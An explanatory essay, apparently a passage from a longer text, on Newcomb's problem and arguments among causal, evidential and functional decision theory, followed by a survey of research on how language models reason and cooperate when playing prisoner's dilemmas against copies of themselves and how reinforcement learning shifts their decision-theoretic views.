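Most people who take one box in Newcomb's problem leave with a million dollars, and most who take both leave with a thousand. Critics of causal decision theorists ask why they aren't rich if they are so rational. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer this kind of test to any argument from dominance, and want to judge decision theories by how much utility they tend to achieve in practice.

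Suppose 1,000 people take one box and 1,000 take both, and the predictor is right about 99% of each group.

| | Box full | Box empty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took one box | 990 people get $1,000,000 | 10 people get $0 | $990,000 |
| Took both boxes | 10 people get $1,001,000 | 990 people get $1,000 | $11,000 |

The averages match Eve's expected utilities because averaging over the people who did something is the same calculation as conditioning on doing it. Carl would compare people who faced the same boxes. Whether the box was full or empty, those who took both got $1,000 more than those who took one. On his view, the one-boxers are richer because the predictor gave most of them a full box, and each of them would have had $1,000 more by taking both. Schwarz accepts that the people who choose irrationally in this problem mostly end up with the million. The Stanford Encyclopedia of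 Philosophy reports the usual causal reply, which is that Newcomb's problem is an unusual case that rewards irrationality.

That reply also assumes a way of supposing acts. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine stopping Carl as he leaves a perfect predictor with his $1,000, and asking what would have happened if he had taken one box. He says he would have left with nothing, which means the perfect predictor would have made a mistake. Gallow thinks many people can hear two true answers to the question. The first is that the predictor would have foreseen the different choice, so Carl would have got the million, and the second is that the prediction would have been the same, so he would have got nothing. Causal theorists need the second answer in order to say that Carl made the best of his situation.

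The result also depends on whom we include in the average. The termite letter, for example, reaches only payers with sound houses and refusers with termites. Suppose 1,000 owners would pay on receiving the letter and 1,000 would refuse, and 1% of each group have termites, which cost an owner $1,000,000. Among owners who receive the letter, each payer loses $1,000 and each refuser loses $1,000,000. Among all owners, payers lose $10,990 on average and refusers lose $10,000. Eve, who pays, can point out that payers do far better among those who get the letter, while Fiona, who refuses, can reply that refusers do better overall. Yudkowsky and Soares favour the comparison among all owners, which Fiona also uses to make her choice.

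In another case, Eve's own record is misleading. She can take $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray hits her brain and makes her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done, and she then needs a $1,000 check-up. If Eve believes she almost always takes the $1, she regards taking the $100 as a sign that a ray has hit her. She expects to lose $900 by taking it, so she takes the $1. Her record will fit this expectation, because she will take the $100 only when a ray has hit her. Carl and Fiona take the $100 and almost always keep it. So comparing Eve's own acts with each other supports her choice, but comparing her with the other agents counts against it.

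Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, says that the argument from riches "doesn't show much", because for almost any two theories there are cases where one does better on average. His example is a choice in several stages where evidential decision theory predictably does worse than causal decision theory. One could just as easily invent a donor who pays people for following a particular theory.

 

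In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) accept that no decision theory can make its followers richest in every case, so they look for a case in which an agent chooses to lose money when it could leave without a loss.

### An offer that takes money from Carl

In their example, a seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one box or neither. Yesterday she put $3 in each box that she predicted he wouldn't buy. Her prediction is right with probability 0.75, and he has no coin or other random device whose outcome she can't predict.

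If he buys a box, it contains $3 only if she was wrong, so his average result is 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25. Eve calculates this figure and keeps her dollar. Fiona also keeps hers if the seller modelled her reasoning. If the seller relied only on statistics about age and education, Fiona would treat the contents as fixed and reason as Carl does.

Carl starts with his probabilities for what the seller predicted he would do: p₀ for buying nothing, p₁ for buying box 1 and p₂ for buying box 2. Box 1 contains money if she predicted that he would buy nothing or buy box 2, which has probability p₀ + p₂. Box 2 contains money with probability p₀ + p₁. These probabilities sum to 1 + p₀, because p₀ + p₁ + p₂ = 1, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more. Carl therefore expects to gain at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 from one of the boxes, and he buys it. Once he has paid, he agrees with the seller that the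 box is probably empty and worth only $0.75.

The seller only needs to predict slightly better than chance. If she is right 60% of the time about which box Carl will buy, she can put $2.25 in the box she predicts he won't buy. He then expects to gain at least 12.5 cents but loses 10 cents on average.

The 25-cent loss is an average over purchases, which is again how Eve calculates. Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge that the two sides disagree about what an expectation is, so they add a stage that produces a guaranteed loss. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. Carl can't commit on Monday to refusing the boxes. He forecasts his purchase as he would forecast anyone else's, expects to lose 25 cents, and pays the 20 cents. He could have lost nothing by refusing both offers.

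This is a much better argument against Carl, because it uses his own probabilities on both days. On Monday he expects Tuesday's purchase to lose money, and on Tuesday he expects the same purchase to make money. The argument still needs the premise that a rational agent's choices at different times shouldn't add up to a certain loss. Like Hammond's argument, it connects separate choices. But many people accept expected utility because of arguments about certain losses, and Oesterheld and Conitzer think it would be odd to accept those arguments but reject this one.

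Carl might reply that he would be unpredictable. If he chose by tossing a coin whose result the seller couldn't foresee, he would find money half the time and gain 50 cents on average. But the seller could watch for coins and empty both boxes if she saw one, and Carl would then prefer to choose without a coin. People are also fairly predictable even when they try not to be. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and won 61% more often than it lost. If Carl were a deterministic computer program, a seller with his source code could work out his choice.

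Carl might also defend changing his mind between Monday and Tuesday by comparing it to Newcomb's problem. There he would commit to taking one box before the predictor examined him but take both afterwards, and most decision theorists find this acceptable because by then he can no longer influence the prediction. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that Carl loses no influence between Monday and Tuesday, since the seller made her prediction on Sunday. The only difference is that by Tuesday the purchase is a present choice rather than a future one. Their survey of replies contains no good answer on behalf of causal decision theory.

 

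Some repairs to causal decision theory don't help. One is to require that an act be ratifiable, meaning that it still looks best to Carl when he is sure he will do it. None of his options is ratifiable. If he were sure he would buy box 1, he would prefer box 2, and if he were sure he would buy nothing, he would think both boxes were probably full and would prefer to buy one.

Another repair is for Carl to follow whatever plan he would have committed to on Monday. He then refuses to pay the 20 cents, but he still loses money on average if the seller offers him the boxes with no earlier stage. His choice in Newcomb's problem would also depend on trivial details. He would take both boxes unless he had faced an earlier decision, such as whether to eat a peppermint, on the day before the predictor examined him. He would then take one box, because he would have had an earlier point from which to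 plan.

A more promising repair is to give Carl several sets of probabilities and have him judge each act by the set that is worst for it. Suppose one set gives box 1 a 0.25 chance of containing money, and another gives box 2 the same chance. Buying either box then has an expected loss of 25 cents under its worst set, so he declines. He still takes both of Newcomb's boxes, because doing so is worth $1,000 more under every set. Carl keeps his way of supposing acts, but an act no longer amounts to a single lottery, so the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem alone doesn't determine how he should rank his acts.

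Yudkowsky and Soares describe a similar failure in a case based on an old story. Death will come for Carl tomorrow in either Damascus or Aleppo, and has perfectly predicted which city Carl will be in. Someone offers to sell Carl, for $1, a truly random coin that Death can't predict. Tossing it to choose a city would give him a half chance of surviving. Carl knows that without the coin he will certainly die. But he holds Death's location fixed when he evaluates each city, so one of them always seems to offer at least a half chance of survival, and he refuses to buy the coin.

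Traders can exploit Eve as well. Anyone able to send the termite letter can collect $1,000 from her whenever her house is sound. Conitzer's *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (2017) constructs a series of bets that guarantees a loss for an agent like Eve. Beauty wakes in black or white rooms, and she loses because she treats her decision in a white room as evidence about her decisions in black ones. She could avoid the loss by refusing to draw that inference, but Conitzer finds this unappealing. If the story added that a brain examination had shown the colour of the room doesn't affect how she decides, she would have good reason to draw the inference.

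### Would an agent keep her own rule?

Suppose Carl learns on Thursday that a predictor will examine him on Friday and offer him Newcomb's boxes on Saturday. If he can bind himself on Thursday to take one box, doing so will influence the prediction. By his own causal calculation, binding himself is worth $990,000 and staying free is worth $11,000, so he should be willing to pay up to $979,000 for the commitment. On Saturday, after the prediction has been made, the same commitment would gain him nothing and cost him $1,000. Copying works the same way. If Carl commits to cooperating before someone copies him, both copies inherit the commitment and each gets 1 instead of 0. After the copying, he could bind only himself.

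Yudkowsky and Soares consider it a flaw in a decision theory if the theory advises an agent to stop following it. This argument uses Carl's own probabilities, so he can't call it circular, but it doesn't lead him to Fiona's rule. On Thursday, he has no reason to give up $1,000 if the predictor examined him on Wednesday. He should adopt the rule of taking one box if the prediction comes after Thursday and both boxes if it came before.

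Even then, which disposition to acquire is a different question from which act to choose. If someone paid a million dollars to people who were afraid of flying, the fear would be worth acquiring, but flying would be no more dangerous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that a causal theorist can similarly recommend cultivating a disposition to take one box while holding that taking one box is irrational. Carl may have been foolish not to prepare on Thursday, but on Saturday he can admit the mistake and still argue that taking both boxes is now best.

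This reply answers the objection, though it leaves Carl hoping to become someone who will do what he considers irrational. Eve needs a similar reply for the version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that she would pay to commit to taking one box before seeing what is inside, but would take both afterward. Fiona has no reason to change her rule in these cases, but she would have one if someone paid agents to follow Carl's rule. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the argument from self-endorsement gets its force from the argument from utility, so a reader who rejects their way of comparing results has less reason to be persuaded by self-endorsement.

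### Should free information ever be unwelcome?

The walker with the umbrella shows why Good's theorem, that an agent never has reason to refuse free information, holds in ordinary cases. If the probability of rain is 0.6, taking the umbrella is worth 5 on the first scale and leaving it is worth 4. If she can check a perfect forecast first, she will take the umbrella when it will rain, which is worth 5, and leave it when it won't, which is worth 10. Her prospects are then worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7. She gains because she can choose the better act for the weather.

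This calculation uses the same 0.6 whether or not she checks the forecast, and whichever act she chooses. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) notes that the theorem requires independence between acts and states, and that extra information can lower expected utility when acts change the probabilities of the states. Eve's refusal to look inside Newcomb's opaque box is an example.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue from the value of information against Eve's theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nielsen (2024) argues for the stronger claim that only causal decision theory respects the value of information. Wells raises a related worry in *Evidence and Rationalization*. A student who ought to study for a test but doesn't want to might look for a way to make it true that she shouldn't. Wells thinks this kind of rationalisation is impossible, but shows that if evidential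 decision theory is true, it is possible and sometimes advisable.

Carl sometimes has reason to avoid information too. In Schwarz's blog post *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, an agent can look out of the window to see whether it is raining before choosing between a black box and a white box. A reliable predictor has put money in only one of them. If she expected the agent to look, she put $1 in the black box. If she expected him not to look, she put $2 in the white box. Carl thinks each prediction equally likely. If he doesn't look, he will take the white box, which is worth $1 to him. If he looks, he will become confident that she predicted it and take the black box, which he currently values at only 50 cents, so he would rather not find out whether it is raining.

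In another case from the post, a psychologist has put $1 in whichever box Carl would choose if he had no evidence about where the money was. A friend offers Carl a note that names the right box with probability 0.9. Carl can expect the full dollar if he ignores the note, but only 90 cents if he reads it, because he will then follow it.

If these cases are right, Nielsen's result must depend on conditions that exclude them. Carl and Eve will then disagree about which conditions are reasonable, for the same reasons as before. Carl thinks looking into Newcomb's box is harmless because it can't change what is inside, while Eve thinks a bad sign is a reason not to look.

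In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow argue that Good's theorem may be false, and that the correct advice is to make your act depend on the answer to a question. Looking first is rational only when it makes your act depend on the answer, as it would for the walker, who takes the umbrella only if the forecast is rain. Eve would take both boxes whatever she saw in the opaque one, so looking wouldn't make her act depend on its contents. Someone who already accepts evidential decision theory can therefore explain why Eve's aversion to looking is harmless, and the value of information gives them little reason to change their mind.

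### What would actually happen?

Another argument for Carl's probabilities starts from the idea that an agent wants whichever act is in fact best but, not knowing which that is, has to estimate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bacon (2022) shows that only causal decision theory maximises the expectation of an act's actual value, which he considers the basic quantity for guiding action. In Newcomb's problem, an act's actual value is most naturally what it would pay given what is already in the box. Averaging these payments using the probability that the box is full gives Carl's figures.

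But an agent does only one of the two acts, so the actual value of the other is the value of what would have happened if the agent had done it. Eve can deny that this value should guide her. Fiona can accept that it should and say that if she had taken both boxes, the box would have been empty. Bacon's result therefore explains the appeal of Carl's rule to someone who already supposes acts as he does.

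Causal theorists disagree among themselves about what would have happened. Brian Hedden argued in 2023 that counterfactual decision theory is different from causal decision theory and better. In one of his examples, you want a window broken, and someone has already thrown a rock that will break it. If you throw a rock too, yours will knock the first one aside and break the window. Your throw would cause the window to break, but the window will break anyway, so throwing wastes effort. Gallow replies that every version of causal decision theory already rules out throwing, because agents who follow it should consider what they can influence, and you can't influence whether the window breaks.

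A harder case in their dispute is a choice between two bets on Q, the claim that the laws of nature and the initial state of the universe together entail that you take bet A. You are almost certain that the laws are deterministic.

| | Q true | Q false |
|---|---|---|
| Take bet A | Win $1 | Lose $10 |
| Take bet B | Win $10 | Lose $1 |

Bet B is $9 better in each column. But if you take A under deterministic laws, Q is true and you win $1, and if you take B, Q is false and you lose $1. Gallow explains that causal decision theory's answer depends on what we hold fixed when we imagine a different choice. Some philosophers let the microscopic details of the distant past vary. This gives you control over the payout of bet A, and every version of causal decision theory then recommends A. Others hold the whole distant past fixed and imagine a small violation of the actual laws, which makes the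 case more complicated.

Gallow, in *Decision and foreknowledge*, argues that some supposed problems for causal decision theory are really problems for theories of subjunctive supposition. The deflationary view of copies and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is similar, because in both cases the theory needs an input it doesn't supply.

### From everyday choices to Newcomb's problem

Neal takes a different approach in his August 2026 defence of causal decision theory. He thinks the debate over Newcomb's problem has lasted 57 years because philosophers haven't described the problem concretely enough for common sense to apply. He starts with everyday decisions, then moves to a simpler "impersonal" Newcomb problem, and then to the standard one, with a predictor who uses ordinary statistical patterns. If it is right to ignore what you can't affect in the everyday decisions, and nothing relevant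 changes between the cases, then it is right to take both boxes in the standard problem.

This isn't circular, since many people share the everyday intuitions before they have heard of any decision theory. But Eve shares them too. According to the tickle defence, knowing her own desires usually leads her to choose as Carl does in everyday life. Neal's conditions for a genuine Newcomb problem rule that defence out, because they require that, given her choice, nothing a participant knows about herself should change her confidence in the prediction. Eve can say that this difference is the relevant one, and that common sense about everyday cases doesn't cover genuine Newcomb problems.

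Neal's argument that Carl should take one box against a predictor who simulates him requires only a small probability that Carl is the simulation. Taking one box gains the real person $1,000,000 if Carl is the simulation and costs $1,000 if he isn't. Assuming Carl wants the real person to get the money either way, he should take one box if his probability of being the simulation is above about 0.001. When the predictor runs several unreliable simulations, Neal finds that choosing at random may be best.

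Carl and Fiona would then often act alike. Both would take two boxes against a predictor who uses only age and education, and one box against a predictor who simulates them. But if the predictor worked out what their reasoning would conclude without creating anything Carl could mistake for himself, Carl would take both boxes and Fiona would take one. Neal's argument gives Fiona no reason to change her mind about that case unless she already agrees that only what her act can cause should matter.

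## Which probabilities do language models use when they face a copy?

Most copy problems are thought experiments, but language models can now face real ones. A company can run thousands of instances of the same model at once, and when two of them negotiate or play a game, each faces a copy of itself.

Two instances of a language model are less alike than the exact copies in earlier examples. They share their weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds, so both have the same probability of giving any particular answer to the same prompt. But each instance usually picks its words partly at random, so their answers can differ.

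### Cooperation with a similar player

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. In the prompt, the researchers told each model to maximise its own points. They also told it how similar the other player's decision-making was to its own, from 0% to 100%, and that the other player had the same information. They collected ten answers from each model at each similarity level.

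When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. The similarity score changed most of them.

| Model | Response to the similarity score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Always defect at 0% and always cooperate at 100%, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Always defects |
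| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperates 70% of the time at a score of 80%, then falls back to 0% at higher scores |
| GPT-4o | Mixes the two acts at every score, cooperating slightly more as it rises |

A score of 60% does not by itself define a lottery over an act's outcomes. The model must also decide whether the score is relevant and, if so, what the other player would do when the two don't match. The table shows the expected points at 60% under three assumptions.

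| Assumption about the other player | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the same choice with probability 0.6, otherwise defects | 1.2 | 1 |
| Makes the same choice with probability 0.6, otherwise does the opposite | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Cooperates with probability c, whatever this player does | 2c | 2c + 1 |

A model that expects a non-matching player to defect should cooperate when the score is above 50%. If it expects such a player to choose the opposite of what it chooses, it should cooperate only when the score is above 75%. A model that treats the other player's choice as fixed should never cooperate. Carl, who follows causal decision theory (CDT), reasons this way.

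Kundu and colleagues found all three assumptions in the reasoning the models wrote before answering. Most models that used the score as a probability assumed that a non-matching player would defect. In one answer at a score of 80%, Claude Haiku 4.5 valued cooperating at 1.6 and defecting at 1.4, the figures that result if a non-matching player makes the opposite choice. GPT 5.4 mini held the other player's choice fixed and defected even at 100%.

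The researchers also tried a version that ranked the outcomes without giving points. The models made up point values, usually those of the standard game.

### The similarity equilibrium

Kundu and colleagues propose a theory of how the models choose. Suppose that two players follow the same strategy s and one of them considers switching to another strategy, t. She assumes that the other player will switch with her with probability b, and will otherwise stay with s. They are in a similarity equilibrium if no switch looks worthwhile to either of them on this assumption:

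u(s, s) ≥ u(t, b × t + (1 − b) × s) for every strategy t.

Here u is a player's expected points as a function of her own strategy and the other player's, in that order. The second argument on the right-hand side is a mixture of t and s.

If b is 0, each player assumes that she would switch alone. This gives the Nash equilibrium, the standard solution in game theory, in which neither player gains by changing her strategy while the other keeps hers. If b is 1, each player assumes that the other would always switch too, as an exact copy would, so both must follow the best shared strategy. Values in between cover players who are similar but not identical.

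In the prisoner's dilemma above, a player in a pair of defectors gets 1 and would expect 2b from switching to cooperation. A player in a pair of cooperators gets 2 and would expect b × 1 + (1 − b) × 3 = 3 − 2b from switching to defection. So the only equilibrium is mutual defection when b is below one half and mutual cooperation when b is above one half. Some other games have no similarity equilibrium for values of b between 0 and 1.

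For any value of b, each act corresponds to an ordinary lottery and the players rank acts by expected utility, so b serves as a supposition rule. Kundu and colleagues offer the theory as a description of behaviour and don't claim that a rational agent should reason this way. They note that a causal decision theorist who regards the similarity as mere correlation will defect whatever the score.

The theory predicts some of the models' behaviour well. When the researchers made the other player's cooperation worth 3 points more, the predicted threshold fell from 50% to 20%. In this game and one with a larger bonus, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma cooperated almost fully once the score reached somewhere between 10% and 30%. Gemini also switched from defection to cooperation more sharply when it reasoned for longer, as the theory predicts.

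The theory predicts less accurately with three players. In one game, each player can keep a point or put it into a pot, which grows by half before the three share it equally. If nobody is contributing, each player has 1 point and expects 0.5 + b from contributing, so the threshold is again one half. But DeepSeek and Gemma never contributed more than 42% of the time, and Claude Haiku 4.5 never contributed. Only Gemini contributed at high rates from 60% upwards.

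The models also responded to features of the prompt that shouldn't matter. Telling a model that the other player is 40% different should have the same effect as saying that it is 60% similar. But when the prompt stated the difference, Gemma cooperated only at 0% and Claude Haiku 4.5 always defected. In another version, the models were told that the similarity score came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses. Gemini and Claude Haiku 4.5 still cooperated when the score was high. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly ignored it, but at 100% they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively.

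None of the three decision theories explains cooperation based on matching die rolls. Eve, who follows evidential decision theory (EDT), cooperates only if the score is evidence about the other player's choice. Fiona, who follows functional decision theory (FDT), cooperates only if the two players share a procedure. Matching die rolls don't meet either condition.

### How training can reward defection

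Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning, or RL, in which a program grades a model's answers and adjusts the weights to make highly graded answers more likely. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, a research note from August 2026, describes training Kimi K2.6 on games against another instance of itself. Most of the games used the points from the earlier prisoner's dilemma against a copy: 1 each if both cooperate, 0 each if both defect, and 2 for a lone defector, whose partner gets −1. In some games the lone defector got 10 instead. The prompts presented the choice in settings such as two market stalls setting prices or two boats fishing a lake, and never used words like "prisoner" or "decision theory".

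Each round of training had four steps:

1. Kimi answers the same prompt 16 times.
2. The program grades each answer by the average number of points it would earn against the other 15.
3. It subtracts the average grade of the whole group.
4. It makes answers with a positive result more likely and answers with a negative result less likely.

Suppose eight of the 16 answers cooperate. Each cooperating answer is matched with seven other cooperating answers and eight defecting ones, so its grade is (7 − 8)/15, or about −0.07. Each defecting answer is matched with eight cooperating answers and seven other defecting ones, so its grade is 16/15, or about 1.07. The table shows two other cases.

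| Cooperating answers | Grade for cooperating | Grade for defecting | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 of 16 | 0.87 | 2.00 | 0.94 |
| 8 of 16 | −0.07 | 1.07 | 0.50 |
| 1 of 16 | −1.00 | 0.13 | 0.06 |

Defecting always scores above the group average, so training makes it more common, although the average falls as defection spreads and the points for each combination of choices stay the same. Cooperation loses because the program compares answers that face almost the same opponents, just as Carl compares people who faced the same boxes in Newcomb's problem. If the program compared whole groups instead, cooperation would win, since 16 cooperators average 1 point and 16 defectors average 0.

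The training also changed Kimi's answers to abstract questions. The researchers asked it 1,000 times which decision theory is correct, and the trained model was 3.4 times as likely as the original to choose CDT. When the original model preferred a theory other than CDT, it mostly chose FDT or a related theory rather than EDT.

This is good evidence that training on particular games can change a model's general views about decision theory. But the researchers designed the experiment to produce the effect with few resources, and they don't know how large it would be in commercial training. They think developers are unlikely to train models on games so similar to this one, and that the pressure towards CDT may be much weaker in more varied games.

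### Capability and attitudes

The researchers also tested Kimi with DTBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about predictors, copies and similar agents. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, DTBench has 407 capability questions with correct answers, such as what CDT recommends in a given case. Random guessing scores 40% on these. The other 130 are attitude questions, which have no correct answers and test what a model would recommend, for example what it would do itself.

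After the training, 24 of Kimi's attitude answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and two moved the other way. Only three of the 24 were about prisoner's dilemmas against copies. Seven involved predictors, and three were abstract. Kimi still got nearly 90% of the capability questions right, so the training hadn't simply removed its ability to work out what EDT recommends.

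Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answers 98% of the capability questions correctly. Caspar Oesterheld wrote most of the questions, and another specialist, Emery Cooper, checked them all. A model that scores this high knows what each theory recommends, so confusion about the theories can't explain its attitudes.

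Models that do better on the capability questions also tend to reject CDT on the attitude questions. The correlation is about 0.8 across all the models tested. It is strongest among Anthropic's models, at 0.97, compared with 0.55 among OpenAI's.

Nobody has established why more capable models tend to favour EDT over CDT. One suggestion is that all models lean towards EDT and more capable ones are better at acting on it. But general capability still predicts a model's attitude to a scenario after controlling for how well the model answers capability questions about that scenario. Another possibility is that newer models have learned more from LessWrong, where most people favour taking one box. Among Anthropic's leading models, release date predicts the rejection of CDT as well as capability does, so the correlation with capability doesn't show that better reasoning leads a model to reject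 CDT.

The attitude scores also contain some noise. In a comment on *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a blog post about one of Anthropic's models, Cooper gives an example in which an AI assistant notices that a training program will make an agent behave more like a causal decision theorist, and the model has to say whether the assistant must warn the programmer. Claude Opus 4.7 answered no all four times, which counts as the CDT answer, but someone who rejects CDT could also think the warning unnecessary.

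DTBench also barely distinguishes Eve from Fiona, because EDT and FDT imply the same answer to most of its questions. When the Kimi researchers asked models directly for their favourite theory, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each chose FDT all 100 times.

### Learning about others from one's own act

A language model predicts text, including the text it is about to write, so it can predict its own choices as it predicts anyone else's. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops a theory of such agents. In standard reinforcement learning theory, an agent predicts how its surroundings will respond to each act but treats its own way of choosing as separate from the world. An embedded agent instead assigns probabilities to whole universes, each including its own behaviour and everyone else's. When it considers an act, it updates these probabilities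 as if it had observed itself doing the act.

For example, suppose an embedded agent is about to play the game from Kimi's training against a copy. It thinks that two universes are equally likely. In one, it and its copy each cooperate with probability 0.9, and in the other, with probability 0.1. If the agent supposes that it cooperates, the probability of the more cooperative universe rises to 0.9. The copy then cooperates with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If the agent supposes that it defects, the copy cooperates with probability 0.18, by the same reasoning. Cooperating is worth 2 × 0.82 − 1 = 0.64 and defecting is worth 2 × 0.18 = 0.36, so the agent cooperates.

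Meulemans and colleagues point out that this is Eve's supposition rule. They also argue that an embedded agent that favours simple hypotheses will give extra probability to universes containing agents like itself, even before seeing any evidence of them, because one program that runs twice has a shorter description than two unrelated programs.

Eve cooperates only because she is unsure how likely she is to cooperate. If she knew that she was in the more cooperative universe, she would expect the copy to cooperate with probability 0.9 whatever she did, because their random choices are independent. Cooperating would be worth 0.8 and defecting 1.8, so she would defect. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* makes the same point about a model that has measured how often it cooperates. Being somewhat unsure may not be enough to make Eve cooperate. If she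 thinks that every probability of cooperating from 0 to 1 is equally likely, choosing to cooperate raises her probability that the copy cooperates only to two thirds. Cooperating is then worth 1/3 and defecting 2/3.

In a later paper, *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation*, Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) report that AI agents built on models of this kind settle into stable cooperation in simple social dilemmas when they plan ahead. According to the paper, this happens because each agent infers that its partner behaves similarly, so its own decision to cooperate predicts that the partner will cooperate too.

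### Caring about the other player

Another possible explanation is that a model reasons like Carl and cooperates because it cares how many points its copy gets. In both of the two-player games above, a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 2, whatever the other does. If Carl values each of the other player's points at w of his own, cooperating is worth 2w − 1 more to him than defecting. For a self-interested player who expects the other to switch with her with probability b, cooperating is worth 2b − 1 more. Carl therefore cooperates if w is above one half, and the self-interested player does so if b is above one half.

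Changing the points doesn't help distinguish them. If cooperating gives the other player 5 points instead of 2, both thresholds fall to 0.2. Raising the similarity score may not help either, because Carl might care more about players who resemble him. The same behaviour looks like concern for the other player if an observer assumes that the model holds that player's choice fixed, and like self-interest if the observer assumes that the model treats its own choice as evidence of the other player's.

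This is a practical problem because an observer can't work out a model's utilities from its choices without knowing which lottery the model associates with each option.

Telling the model that its copy has already cooperated can separate the explanations. Eve, who is self-interested, then defects because she can no longer learn anything about the copy's choice from her own. Carl still cooperates if he values the copy's points more than half as much as his own.

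Another is to vary who the other player is. Cuhel, Za and Panos, in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven models. The models cooperated just as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with theirs as with a correlated instance of themselves. This is strong evidence against special concern for copies, although a model could still care about anyone who reasons as it does.

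General cooperativeness can't explain the main result in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, because the same models defected when the prompt didn't mention similarity. Some models may still be cooperative in general. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) describes large differences in cooperation between models from different companies.

### The reasons that models give

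The models' written reasoning supports the self-interested explanation. Kundu and colleagues had another language model check it for 17 kinds of justification. Maximising one's own points was an important reason for every model, while maximising everyone's total was mostly absent. As the similarity score rose, the models referred more often to superrationality, Douglas Hofstadter's idea that players in the same position will probably reach the same decision and should take this into account. Superrationality appeared in up to 96% of the reasoning.

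This is useful evidence, but the prompt told the models to maximise their own points, so they might mention self-interest because of that instruction, whatever led to the choice. The classification also depends on a language model's judgement.

Models also sometimes made opposite choices from the same premise. At a score of 80%, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned in some answers that both players would see defection as the better choice and therefore defect. In others, it used the similarity to calculate that cooperating was worth more. At 50%, Kimi K2.6 found the two acts equally good in two answers, but cooperated in one and defected in the other.

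Kimi's opinions after training also depended on how the researchers asked. It never called cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma against a copy irrational before training, but did so 18 times out of 20 afterwards. Yet when the researchers asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the same game, it answered no all 20 times, both before and after training. In its reasoning, the trained model seemed to persuade itself that cooperation was rational.

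A better test would measure the model's utilities separately, using choices that don't depend on what anyone else does. For example, researchers could offer a model either 1 point for itself or some chance of 2 points for its copy. If it is indifferent when the chance is 0.8, and each extra point is worth the same to it, it values the copy's points at 1/(2 × 0.8) = 0.625 of its own. It would then cooperate even if it reasoned like Carl. If the copy's points were worth nothing to it, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma would be much better evidence that it reasons like Eve or Fiona. The researchers must not offer the copy the same choice, because Eve would then treat giving points away as evidence that the copy would give her points too, and her choice would again depend on both her utilities and her supposition rule.
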